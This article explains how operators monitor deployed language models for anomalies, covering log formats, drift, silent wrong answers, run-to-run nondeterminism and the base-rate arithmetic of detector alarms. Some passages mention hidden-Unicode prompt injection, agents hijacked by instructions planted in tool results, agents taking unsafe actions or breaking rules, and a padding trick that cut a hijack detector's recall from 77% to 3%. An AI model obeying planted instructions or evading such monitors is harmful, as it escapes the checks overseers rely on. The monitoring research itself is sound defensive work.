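# Monitoring AI interactions in production for anomalous behaviour

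## What is monitored, and what counts as an anomaly

Companies that run language models for the public record how people use them and check those records for signs of problems. Part of this work is anomaly detection, the search for interactions or periods that depart from the system's normal behaviour. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons why testing before release is not enough. Controlled tests leave out most of what real users do. Language models are also nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, so a test that passed once may fail the next time.

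NIST held workshops on the subject in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants wanted monitoring but were much less sure what to monitor. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one of them said, and another did not know what the plan was once an anomaly turned up.

### The log of one interaction

Take an online shop whose customer-service agent runs on a language model. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which here means other software such as the shop's order database. A customer has opened a pair of headphones bought three weeks ago and asks whether the shop will take them back. The model requests an order lookup, a search over the shop's help pages brings back two passages about returns, and the model writes its answer. With invented values, the log might look like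 this:

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The shop's standing instructions and the customer's question |
| Tool call | `lookup_order`, with the order number; result: headphones, delivered 21 days ago |
| Retrieved text | Two help-page passages, with relevance scores of 0.91 and 0.78 |
| Answer | "Yes. You have 30 days to return them for a full refund." |
| Token counts | 1,850 in, 64 out, over two model calls |
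| Latency | 2.4 seconds |
| Stop reason | `tool_calls` for the first model call, `stop` for the second |
| Model version | `helper-large` in the request, `helper-large-0412` in the response |
| User feedback | Thumbs up |

An interaction is a prompt with its context, together with the system's answer. A session is a connected series of interactions by one user or within one agent task. For example, if a customer asks for a refund and then asks when it will arrive, the two interactions belong to the same session. A session's trace is the recorded sequence of its model calls, tool calls and results.

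Most of these entries have a standard name. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data software emits about its own operation, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* do this for language models. A span is the record of one timed operation. In the example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the agent's whole run is one span, with a smaller span under it for each model call and each tool call. A span's fields include the error type, the stop reason and the token counts. Separate fields record the name of the model requested and the name of the model that responded, which helps when a provider has changed something. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* define a further record that attaches a quality score to an answer, with a label and an explanation.

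The default settings matter more than the list of fields. Prompts and answers can contain personal data and take up a lot of space, so OpenTelemetry tells software makers not to capture them unless the operator opts in. The same goes for retrieved documents and for the arguments and results of tool calls. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. An operator who keeps the defaults would know that the headphone answer took 2.4 seconds and 64 tokens, but could not find out what it said.

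### Odd, drifting, wrong and new

To identify unusual interactions, the operator compares new behaviour with a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. For the shop, this might be the last four weeks of logs. An anomaly is an interaction or period that departs from the baseline by more than ordinary variation. It need not involve a fault, and people often use the word for four different situations.

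An anomaly can be a single odd output. For example, the agent might answer a question about delivery times by repeating the same sentence until it hits the token limit. The answer is twenty times the usual length, the stop reason is `length`, and the next thousand answers are normal. Hardware can cause such outputs. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites faulty graphics processors that produced gibberish.

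Drift is a lasting change in inputs, outputs or the relation between them. Suppose the provider updates the model, and the average answer grows from 60 words to 95. Each new answer would have looked normal before the update, so the change is visible only across many answers. Another kind of drift is harder to detect because the log looks the same as before. Suppose a shop moves its warehouse and delivery now takes five days instead of two, but nobody updates the help pages. Customers ask the same questions and get the same answers, which are now wrong. Machine-learning engineers call this concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found only two that monitor for it.

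Some faults look normal to a monitor. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days for most goods but only 14 for opened audio equipment, and the search misses the help page that gives this exception. An assistant that tells a customer they have 30 days to return opened headphones is then wrong, but the answer's length, tone, latency and tool calls are all ordinary. The answer also agrees with the retrieved text, so it would pass a check against its sources, and the customer gives it a thumbs up. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen hidden ways for such systems to fail, and several are of this kind. For example, a fluent invention can pass to the next tool or agent with no error signal, a long conversation can exceed the model's input limit so that the earliest instructions are lost, and an answer can have a valid format but break a business rule. The list classifies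 faults drawn from the literature and does not show how common they are.

The last category is harmless novelty. Suppose the shop launches a smartwatch on a Monday, and by noon a third of the questions are about pairing it with a phone, which no customer had asked before. The agent handles them well. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) uses horses to distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties. A zebra among horses is an anomaly because it comes from a different population. A Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier because it is rare but still a horse. A new breed is a novelty because it expands the range of normal horses. The smartwatch questions are novelties in this sense, but a detector that can compare them only with last month's traffic may score them as high as true anomalies.

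"Anomalous" and "wrong" overlap only in part. The repeated sentence is both, the watch questions are only anomalous, and the headphone answer is only wrong. The longer answers after the update are anomalous, but someone has to read them to determine whether they are worse. Naveed and colleagues write of drift in general that an operator can observe a shift in outputs without knowing the right answers, but that the shift alone does not show that the system performs worse.

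### Why error codes and crash alarms miss most of this

Ordinary software alarms track failed operations. Chen and colleagues reproduce a typical one from Microsoft's cloud, which marks a service as unhealthy when more than 4% of its calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. It counted failures such as timeouts and expired credentials. It would not count the headphone answer, the longer answers or the watch questions, because the calls behind them all succeeded. The endlessly repeated sentence also came back as a valid response, and the stop reason is the only hint of a problem.

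In Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, customers or engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors caught the rest. Chen and colleagues also looked closely at a set of high-severity incidents. In 14.5% of these, the service returned a bad result without an error. Most of these results were low-quality answers. In the other cases, content filters let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

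Silent faults explain only part of the gap between 38.3% and 13.7%. Nearly half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The other 85.5% of the severe incidents were failed deployments and degraded performance, which conventional alarms can in principle detect, so those alarms are still worth keeping. The true share of silent faults is probably higher than 14.5%, because a wrong answer that nobody notices never enters the incident database.

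### Modelling the normal or listing the bad

Computer security has long had two approaches to this kind of problem. Anomaly detection, which Dorothy Denning proposed in 1986 for catching intruders, builds a model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Misuse detection flags behaviour that matches a written list of known bad patterns and treats everything else as normal.

One fix in Microsoft's records is a small piece of misuse detection. Certain Unicode characters are invisible on screen but readable by a language model, so an attacker could use them to hide instructions from the user. The engineers added code that strips that range of characters from every request. A customer who asks about a new watch won't trigger this rule, but the rule also doesn't stop attacks that use another method. An anomaly detector may flag an attack that nobody has seen before, but it will almost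 certainly also flag customers' questions about the newly launched watch.

Neither approach helps much with the headphones, because the answer matches no list of bad patterns and fits the model of normal behaviour. To catch it, the operator has to check it against the facts, for example by comparing it with the shop's full returns policy. Many operators of generative systems now use an LLM judge for such checks, which is a language model that assesses another model's output or trace. A judge is closer to misuse detection, since somebody has to describe what a bad answer is, though it can apply the description to cases unlike any example. Naveed and colleagues found that sources on generative AI emphasise LLM judges, while sources on older kinds of machine learning emphasise statistical comparisons with a baseline.

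### Counting hits and false alarms

A signal is a measurable quantity that may reveal an anomaly, such as answer length or the share of requests that the model refuses. A detector combines one or more signals into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The choice of baseline, the data used for comparison, matters as much as the choice of threshold, because a 95-word answer may be long compared with last month's answers but average compared with those produced since a recent update.

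Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 interactions by hand and find 20 faulty ones. A detector has meanwhile flagged 63 of the same 1,000.

| | Faulty | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all interactions that are faulty, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of faulty interactions that the detector flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of normal interactions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged interactions that are faulty, here 14 of 63, or 22%. The table counts any interaction without a fault as normal, even if it is unusual. The watch questions would therefore add to the 49 false positives, and the headphone answer would probably be among the 6 faults the detector missed.

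Even at a 5% false positive rate, more than three in four of the detector's alarms are false, and that proportion rises as faults get rarer. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real faults. If it flagged only its 20 highest scores and 8 of those were real faults, precision would rise to 40% and recall would fall to 40%.

Since each threshold gives a different pair of numbers, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. This is the probability that the detector scores a random faulty case above a random normal one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The table's 20 faulty and 980 normal cases can be paired in 20 × 980 = 19,600 ways. If the faulty case scores higher in 16,660 of these pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not depend on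 the base rate, so the shop cannot use it alone to work out how many of its alarms will be false.

Published "false alarm rates" can be misread because writers divide by different totals. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 11.0% for monitors of generative AI services and 3.8% for other services. These are shares of the incidents that monitors raised, so in the terms above, the monitors had a precision of 89% and 96.2%. The rates don't measure what fraction of normal traffic set off an alarm, and they are based on whole incidents, while the table counts single interactions.

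Evaluating drift detection requires measures of time. The average run length is the mean number of interactions between false alarms while nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time, or the number of interactions, between a real change and the alarm.

### The signals available

The signals fall into six families.

| Family | Typical signals | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Latency, error rate, token counts, stop reasons | Default metadata |
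| Textual | Refusal phrases, repetition, language, broken formatting | The text of the answers |
| Semantic | Distance in meaning from past traffic, LLM judge scores | The text of prompts and answers |
| User behaviour | Ratings, rephrased questions, abandoned sessions | Records from the shop's own application |
| Tool use | Choice and order of tools, invalid arguments, loops | Full traces |
| Model internals | Log probabilities, activations | Access to the model |

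Semantic signals usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together, so the watch questions would show up as a new cluster far from the old ones. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a token, and a run of low values means that the model gave its own wording a low probability. Activations are the intermediate numbers inside the network. The standard attribute list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, has no field for either of these internal signals and no dedicated field for a customer's rating.

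Tool use is worth monitoring separately because an agent can reach a good final answer by a bad route. Naveed and colleagues mention agents that loop, make unnecessary calls, or reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. Their review found limited evidence on how well any of these signals work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report measurements from live production.

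## Repeated-run experiments: how much a healthy system varies

An alarm shouldn't go off for ordinary variation, so the operator needs to know how much a healthy system varies. The most direct way to measure this is to send the same prompt to a working system many times and compare the answers. In most experiments of this kind, on single models and on agents, the wording changes from run to run but the final answer changes much less often. Agents vary more than single models, and many complete a task on one run and fail it on the next.

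### Sampling from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. If $y_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

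$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose the shop's agent is about to answer a question about returns and has only three plausible opening words: "Yes" with a logit of 3, "You" with 2 and "Sure" with 1.

| Temperature | "Yes" | "You" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1, two runs would open with the same word only about half the time, although all three openings can lead to the same correct answer. Runs are also more likely to differ as the text gets longer. If two runs had a 95% chance of agreeing at each token, they would produce the same 64-token answer only about 4% of the time.

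Many operators can't turn sampling off. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned an error when temperature was set to 0. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models also rejected the setting, and the Gemini models accepted but ignored it.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

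Because of rounding, greedy decoding often gives different text for the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A model computes its logits from very long sums that are rounded in this way.

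The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum into pieces, gives them to separate cores and combines the subtotals. The software may also switch to a different program for the same calculation when the batch size changes. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that two such programs can round differently.

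The batch size depends on how many other users are sending requests, so a customer who asks about headphones at a quiet moment may get a slightly different answer from one who asks the same question at a busy moment, though no information passes between customers.

Engineers had often blamed differences between repeated runs on a race between cores, in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Horace He rejected this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). One matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time. A server that received the same set of requests would also return the same answers, but a user can't control what others send.

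Most rounding differences don't change the text, because they affect it only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the text differs between runs, every later token is generated from a different context. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the numerical noise is significant for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. The noise also affects log probabilities when the text stays the same, so a test that tracks them has to allow for it.

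### One prompt, 1,000 times

Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct.

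He then replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical. To measure the slowdown, he requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved one took 42.

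Serving software quickly adopted the idea as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source serving program. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The developers also added a seed that fixes the random draw, so a request can repeat exactly even above temperature 0. vLLM, a rival program, has a similar mode, which its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labelled as beta in November 2026. An earlier version of the page restricted the mode to recent NVIDIA chips, while the current one adds older NVIDIA chips and hardware from AMD and Intel.

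Speed remains the main obstacle. Xin and colleagues measured both programs' deterministic modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token, depending on the set-up. The slowest runs included some on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Their own method, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time, but it needs tuning for each workload. *LLM-42* (2026) applies determinism only to the requests that need it, which adds little overhead when there are few such requests. When every request needs determinism, as in model evaluation, it ran slower than the method in *CoRun* (2026), which pads batches to a fixed shape.

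### How much of the variation matters

Xin and colleagues also measured how load affects results on a standard benchmark of 1,319 school maths problems. They ran the same model, Qwen3-30B, with greedy decoding at three levels of load. The text of the solution changed on 790 problems (60%), but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, because the answers that became wrong roughly balanced those that became right. An alarm that compared texts would have fired on most of the problems, even though accuracy barely changed.

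Other models and tasks vary more. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 95% of the questions in a task about humorous edits to film and band titles, but on only half of the college maths questions. On the humorous-edits task, its full text was never identical across all ten runs. Newer models also vary at temperature 0. In tests for *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 120 different texts in 120 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 33.

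Long answers are less stable, since each extra token is another chance to diverge. Atil and colleagues found this within each model they tested. It particularly affects reasoning models, which write out long chains of working. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, against 211 tokens for a comparable model without reasoning.

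Yuan and colleagues removed most of this variation by using 32-bit numbers. On a larger set of maths problems, the share of answers that diverged fell from over 90% to 2.2%. However, 32-bit arithmetic takes twice the memory and time. An operator who keeps 16-bit numbers has to expect large swings in the length of individual reasoning traces, even when nothing is wrong with the model.

### Agents

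An agent's behaviour can vary at more points, since it chooses tools, fills in their arguments and reacts to the results. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the variation came from the models.

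Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, if one run looks up an order and then searches the help pages, and another only looks up the order, one edit separates them and the similarity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments of the calls were less stable, at 0.69, and the closing messages were identical less than 5% of the time.

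The agents also succeeded more often where the order of their tool calls was more stable, getting 90% of runs right where it was most stable and 61% where it was less stable. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success. Yagubyan recommends comparing an agent's first two tool calls with a reference trace, because 60% of the divergences began there. However, that figure is a share of the differences between runs, many of which are harmless. Vague tasks also reduced consistency and may have made success less likely, so an unusual sequence of tools is probably only a weak warning sign, though a better one than unusual wording.

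The tasks in that study usually took two or three tool calls. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) tested 15 models on longer tasks, including web research and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The researchers scored the stability of each task's outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The average score was low or modest for every model, including those released in 2026.

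Another pair of measures separates what an agent can do from what it does every time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a task succeeded c times in n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^3 on that task is 47%. Researchers then average these estimates over tasks. Pass^3 can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. An agent that always solves one half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50% and a pass^3 of 50%. An agent that solves every task half the time has the same average, but its pass^3 is 12.5%.

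*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for an agent that uses GPT-5 to carry out tasks on a desktop computer. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On the other tasks it solved, about 42% of the total, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, with no change to the agent or the task. A single failed session on such a task is therefore poor evidence that anything has changed.

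The gap depends heavily on the model and the task. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 planning problems in at least one of three runs, but only 14 in all three. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents tried to diagnose each software failure three times. Agents using the weaker of two models solved 32–36% of cases on some runs but not others, compared with 7–8% for the stronger model. A model upgrade can therefore change how much results normally vary as well as the average score, so a baseline from before the upgrade may be too wide or too narrow afterwards.

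### From repeated runs to a baseline

A healthy system's answers to the same prompt vary so much that the baseline has to be a distribution, such as the range of answer lengths, the share of refusals or the frequencies of different tool sequences. If an operator stored one correct answer for each prompt and raised an alarm whenever the text differed, there would be many false alarms.

Each type of prompt needs its own distribution. Suppose the shop's answers about order status average 30 words, with a standard deviation of 8, and its answers about returns average 90. A 90-word answer about order status is 7.5 standard deviations above the average for that type, but looks ordinary if the operator pools all the answers. Pooling can also cause false alarms. If returns rise from 50% to 70% of the questions after Christmas, the overall average grows from 60 words to 72, even though the agent answers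 each type of question as before.

Enough repeated runs can show how much a healthy system's output varies. As *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* notes, five identical outputs rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above 45% that the output changes on each run. A system with a 45% chance of changing would still give five unchanged outputs about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Ruling out a chance above 1% takes about 300 identical runs.

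Live traffic rarely supplies such repeats. *SemanticALLI* (2026) found no exact repeats among 500 test prompts, though 39% were close in meaning to an earlier one. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) puts the rate of close matches at 55% for code generation, 12% for casual chat and 6% for medical questions. So for most live prompts, the operator sees only one of the answers the system might have given. Grouping similar prompts gives an approximate range of answers, but that range mixes the system's own variation with differences between the customers' questions.

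The operator could rerun a sample of live prompts, at extra cost. This is harder for agents, because a second run might issue a second refund, and the order database may have changed since the first run. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the answer is right. On one group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at every task. The shop's wrong answer about headphones would probably recur too, because each run would start from the same incomplete search results.

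### Would deterministic serving solve the problem?

If the shop used greedy decoding and batch-invariant software, the same input would always produce the same answer. But customers would still phrase their questions differently, and each prompt would contain a different order number or date. Such details can change the answer even when they are irrelevant to the question.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models instructions that differed only in the date, covering a whole year of dates and keeping everything else fixed and deterministic. Between the best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school maths. No date was consistently better. They also ran GPT-5.1 twice a day for a week. Both runs on the same day got the same score, but the score on one test varied by up to 4 points between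 days.

A new date affects answers in much the same way as rounding does. It slightly changes the logits, a nearly tied token flips, and the rest of the answer diverges. For one small model, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% of mean accuracy across dates and 0.61% across batch sizes. The difference is modest, but removing the batch effect would still leave at least as much variation from the date, which most users never see. Customers' wording adds more variation, and Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents still do worse when someone rephrases the instructions.

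Agents also face changing surroundings. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller agents with greedy decoding and batch-invariant software. Two became more reliable and one less reliable, but all three still had tasks they solved on some runs and failed on others. One of the improved agents succeeded on 26% of single runs and solved 18% of tasks on all three runs. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the share of tasks solved on all three runs from 61% to 56%.

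Deterministic serving is more useful after an alarm. An engineer can replay a flagged interaction and get exactly the same text, as long as the original also ran in deterministic mode and the log contains the full input, settings and model version. Without deterministic serving, a replay on a quiet test server may produce different text from the original on a busy one. It may also not reproduce the fault, as with a compiler bug at Anthropic in 2025 that appeared only at certain batch sizes.

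## The arithmetic of false alarms when faults are rare

A detector that does well in a test can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm in production, because real faults are rare there. When the shop's staff checked 1,000 interactions, 2% were faulty, and 22% of the interactions the detector flagged were real faults. In a large service, faults may be hundreds of times rarer.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 interactions a day and 100 of them are faulty. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

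| | Faulty | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, so the precision is about 0.9%. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes 336 hours a day, which is full-time work for 42 people.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

The same result follows from a formula. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. A share $\pi r$ of all interactions is both faulty and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)f$ is normal but flagged anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

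$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.009$$

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given a fault (90%) into the chance of a fault given an alarm (0.9%). People who overlook how rare faults are tend to assume that the two are similar, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The rule is easier to use as a ratio:

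$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f} = \frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 90$$

The factor of 90, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly an alarm points to a fault. The alarms do help, since staff who reviewed 10,089 interactions at random would expect to find one fault instead of 90. But there are 9,999 normal interactions for each faulty one, so most alarms are still false.

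Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 100 faults at the same false positive rate would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to $\pi r/(1-\pi)$, which is about 0.009%, or one normal interaction in 11,110. The staff would then have 90 true alarms and 90 false ones to review, which would take six hours.

Published precision figures usually assume that faults are much more common. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that break their rules, reports an LLM judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. Its precision is 60% when 8.1% of cases are faulty. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same judge would raise about 590 alarms for each real fault it caught. The appropriate base rate depends on what the operator is looking for. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious requests at roughly 8%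 of what users send to deployed models, but many of those presumably fail, so the base rate is lower for an operator who wants to find only the successful ones.

### The argument from intrusion detection

The argument was familiar in computer security long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that produced about 1,000,000 log records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, the base rate would be 20 in a million records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

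Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than how well it recognises attacks. The anomaly detectors with published results had false positive rates at least ten times too high for this network. The best detectors of known attack patterns came close to the target, though Axelsson doubted that the test results would hold on real networks.

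The formula also applies to a detector that reads prompts and answers, but the numbers that go into it are harder to establish, because people often disagree about whether an answer is bad, whereas an intrusion either happened or didn't. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used six sets of essays, answers and dialogues that several people had rated. A single rater matched the rounded average of the others between 51% and 73% of the time. Most of those ratings used scales with several levels, and people would probably agree more often on whether an answer is plainly faulty. But with faults this rare, even small errors in the labels are a problem. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of normal interactions as faulty, they would add about 1,000 false faults a day to the 100 real ones.

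The false positive rate also depends on the mix of normal traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested ways for Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One method, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. Even with no change to the detector, if such questions grew from 1% of traffic to 5%, the overall false positive rate would rise from 0.44% to 0.99%.

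Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how precision changes when harmless sessions resemble attacks. A hijacked agent follows instructions an attacker has planted in the result of a tool call. With 2% of sessions hijacked, one detector's precision was 11.7% when the other sessions were plainly harmless and 3.9% when they were harmless but resembled attacks.

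Faults change form too, so recall measured on old faults may not hold for new ones. Axelsson describes a US military evaluation in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not increase, possibly because the background traffic was the same as in training. An operator of a language model can't assume false alarms will stay level, because customers' questions change as well. Abbasi and colleagues cut their detector's recall from 77% to 3% by adding 1,200 characters to the text that contained the planted instructions, though they did not check whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent.

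Axelsson did not settle how much data should count as one case, and operators of language models also have to decide this. Suppose the million interactions form 200,000 sessions of five, with the 100 faults in different sessions. The base rate per session is 0.05%, five times as high as before. If the detector could judge whole sessions with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would rise to 4.3%. But if it still scores single interactions and flags any session that contains a high score, each normal session has five chances to cause a false alarm. The false positive rate per session is then about 4.9%, and precision is again 0.9%.

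### Adding a second check

Few detectors come near a false positive rate of 0.009% on their own, so operators often use a cascade. A detector that needs little compute reads everything, and a slower one that needs more, such as an LLM judge, reads only what the first one flagged. Anthropic, which screens conversations for dangerous weapons requests this way, points out that the first detector can then have a higher false positive rate, because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

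Suppose the judge in the worked example keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. It reads 10,089 interactions and passes on 81 true alarms and 100 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, and staff have six hours of reviews instead of 336. The likelihood ratios of the two checks multiply to 90 × 90 = 8,100, nearly enough to offset the 9,999 normal interactions per fault.

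*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a comparable reduction in a two-day test on security logs. Each day, 422,509 events set off 4,732 detector signals, which the system combined into 85 alerts for a language model to check. Analysts saw 42–47 alerts a day, including some severe ones that skipped the model, and two or three were false. The model calls cost less than a dollar a day. Much of the reduction came from combining related signals before the language model checked them. Signals are harder to combine when each faulty answer is unrelated to the others.

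Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that a detector and a judge built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs, and that a judge that always copies the detector's errors adds nothing. Even a little copying makes the judge less useful. The table assumes that the judge automatically accepts some share of the false alarms, accepts 1% of the rest, and still passes on 81 true alarms.

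| False alarms the judge accepts automatically | False alarms left | Precision | Review hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45% | 6 |
| 1% | 199 | 29% | 9 |
| 10% | 1,090 | 7% | 39 |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1.6% | 171 |

Rao and Callison-Burch compared cheap classifiers with LLM judges on several kinds of text and found that their errors overlapped heavily. On the answers that one classifier got wrong with the most confidence, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. Sending the classifier's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The study tested ratings of quality, so the overlap for rare faults could be larger or smaller.

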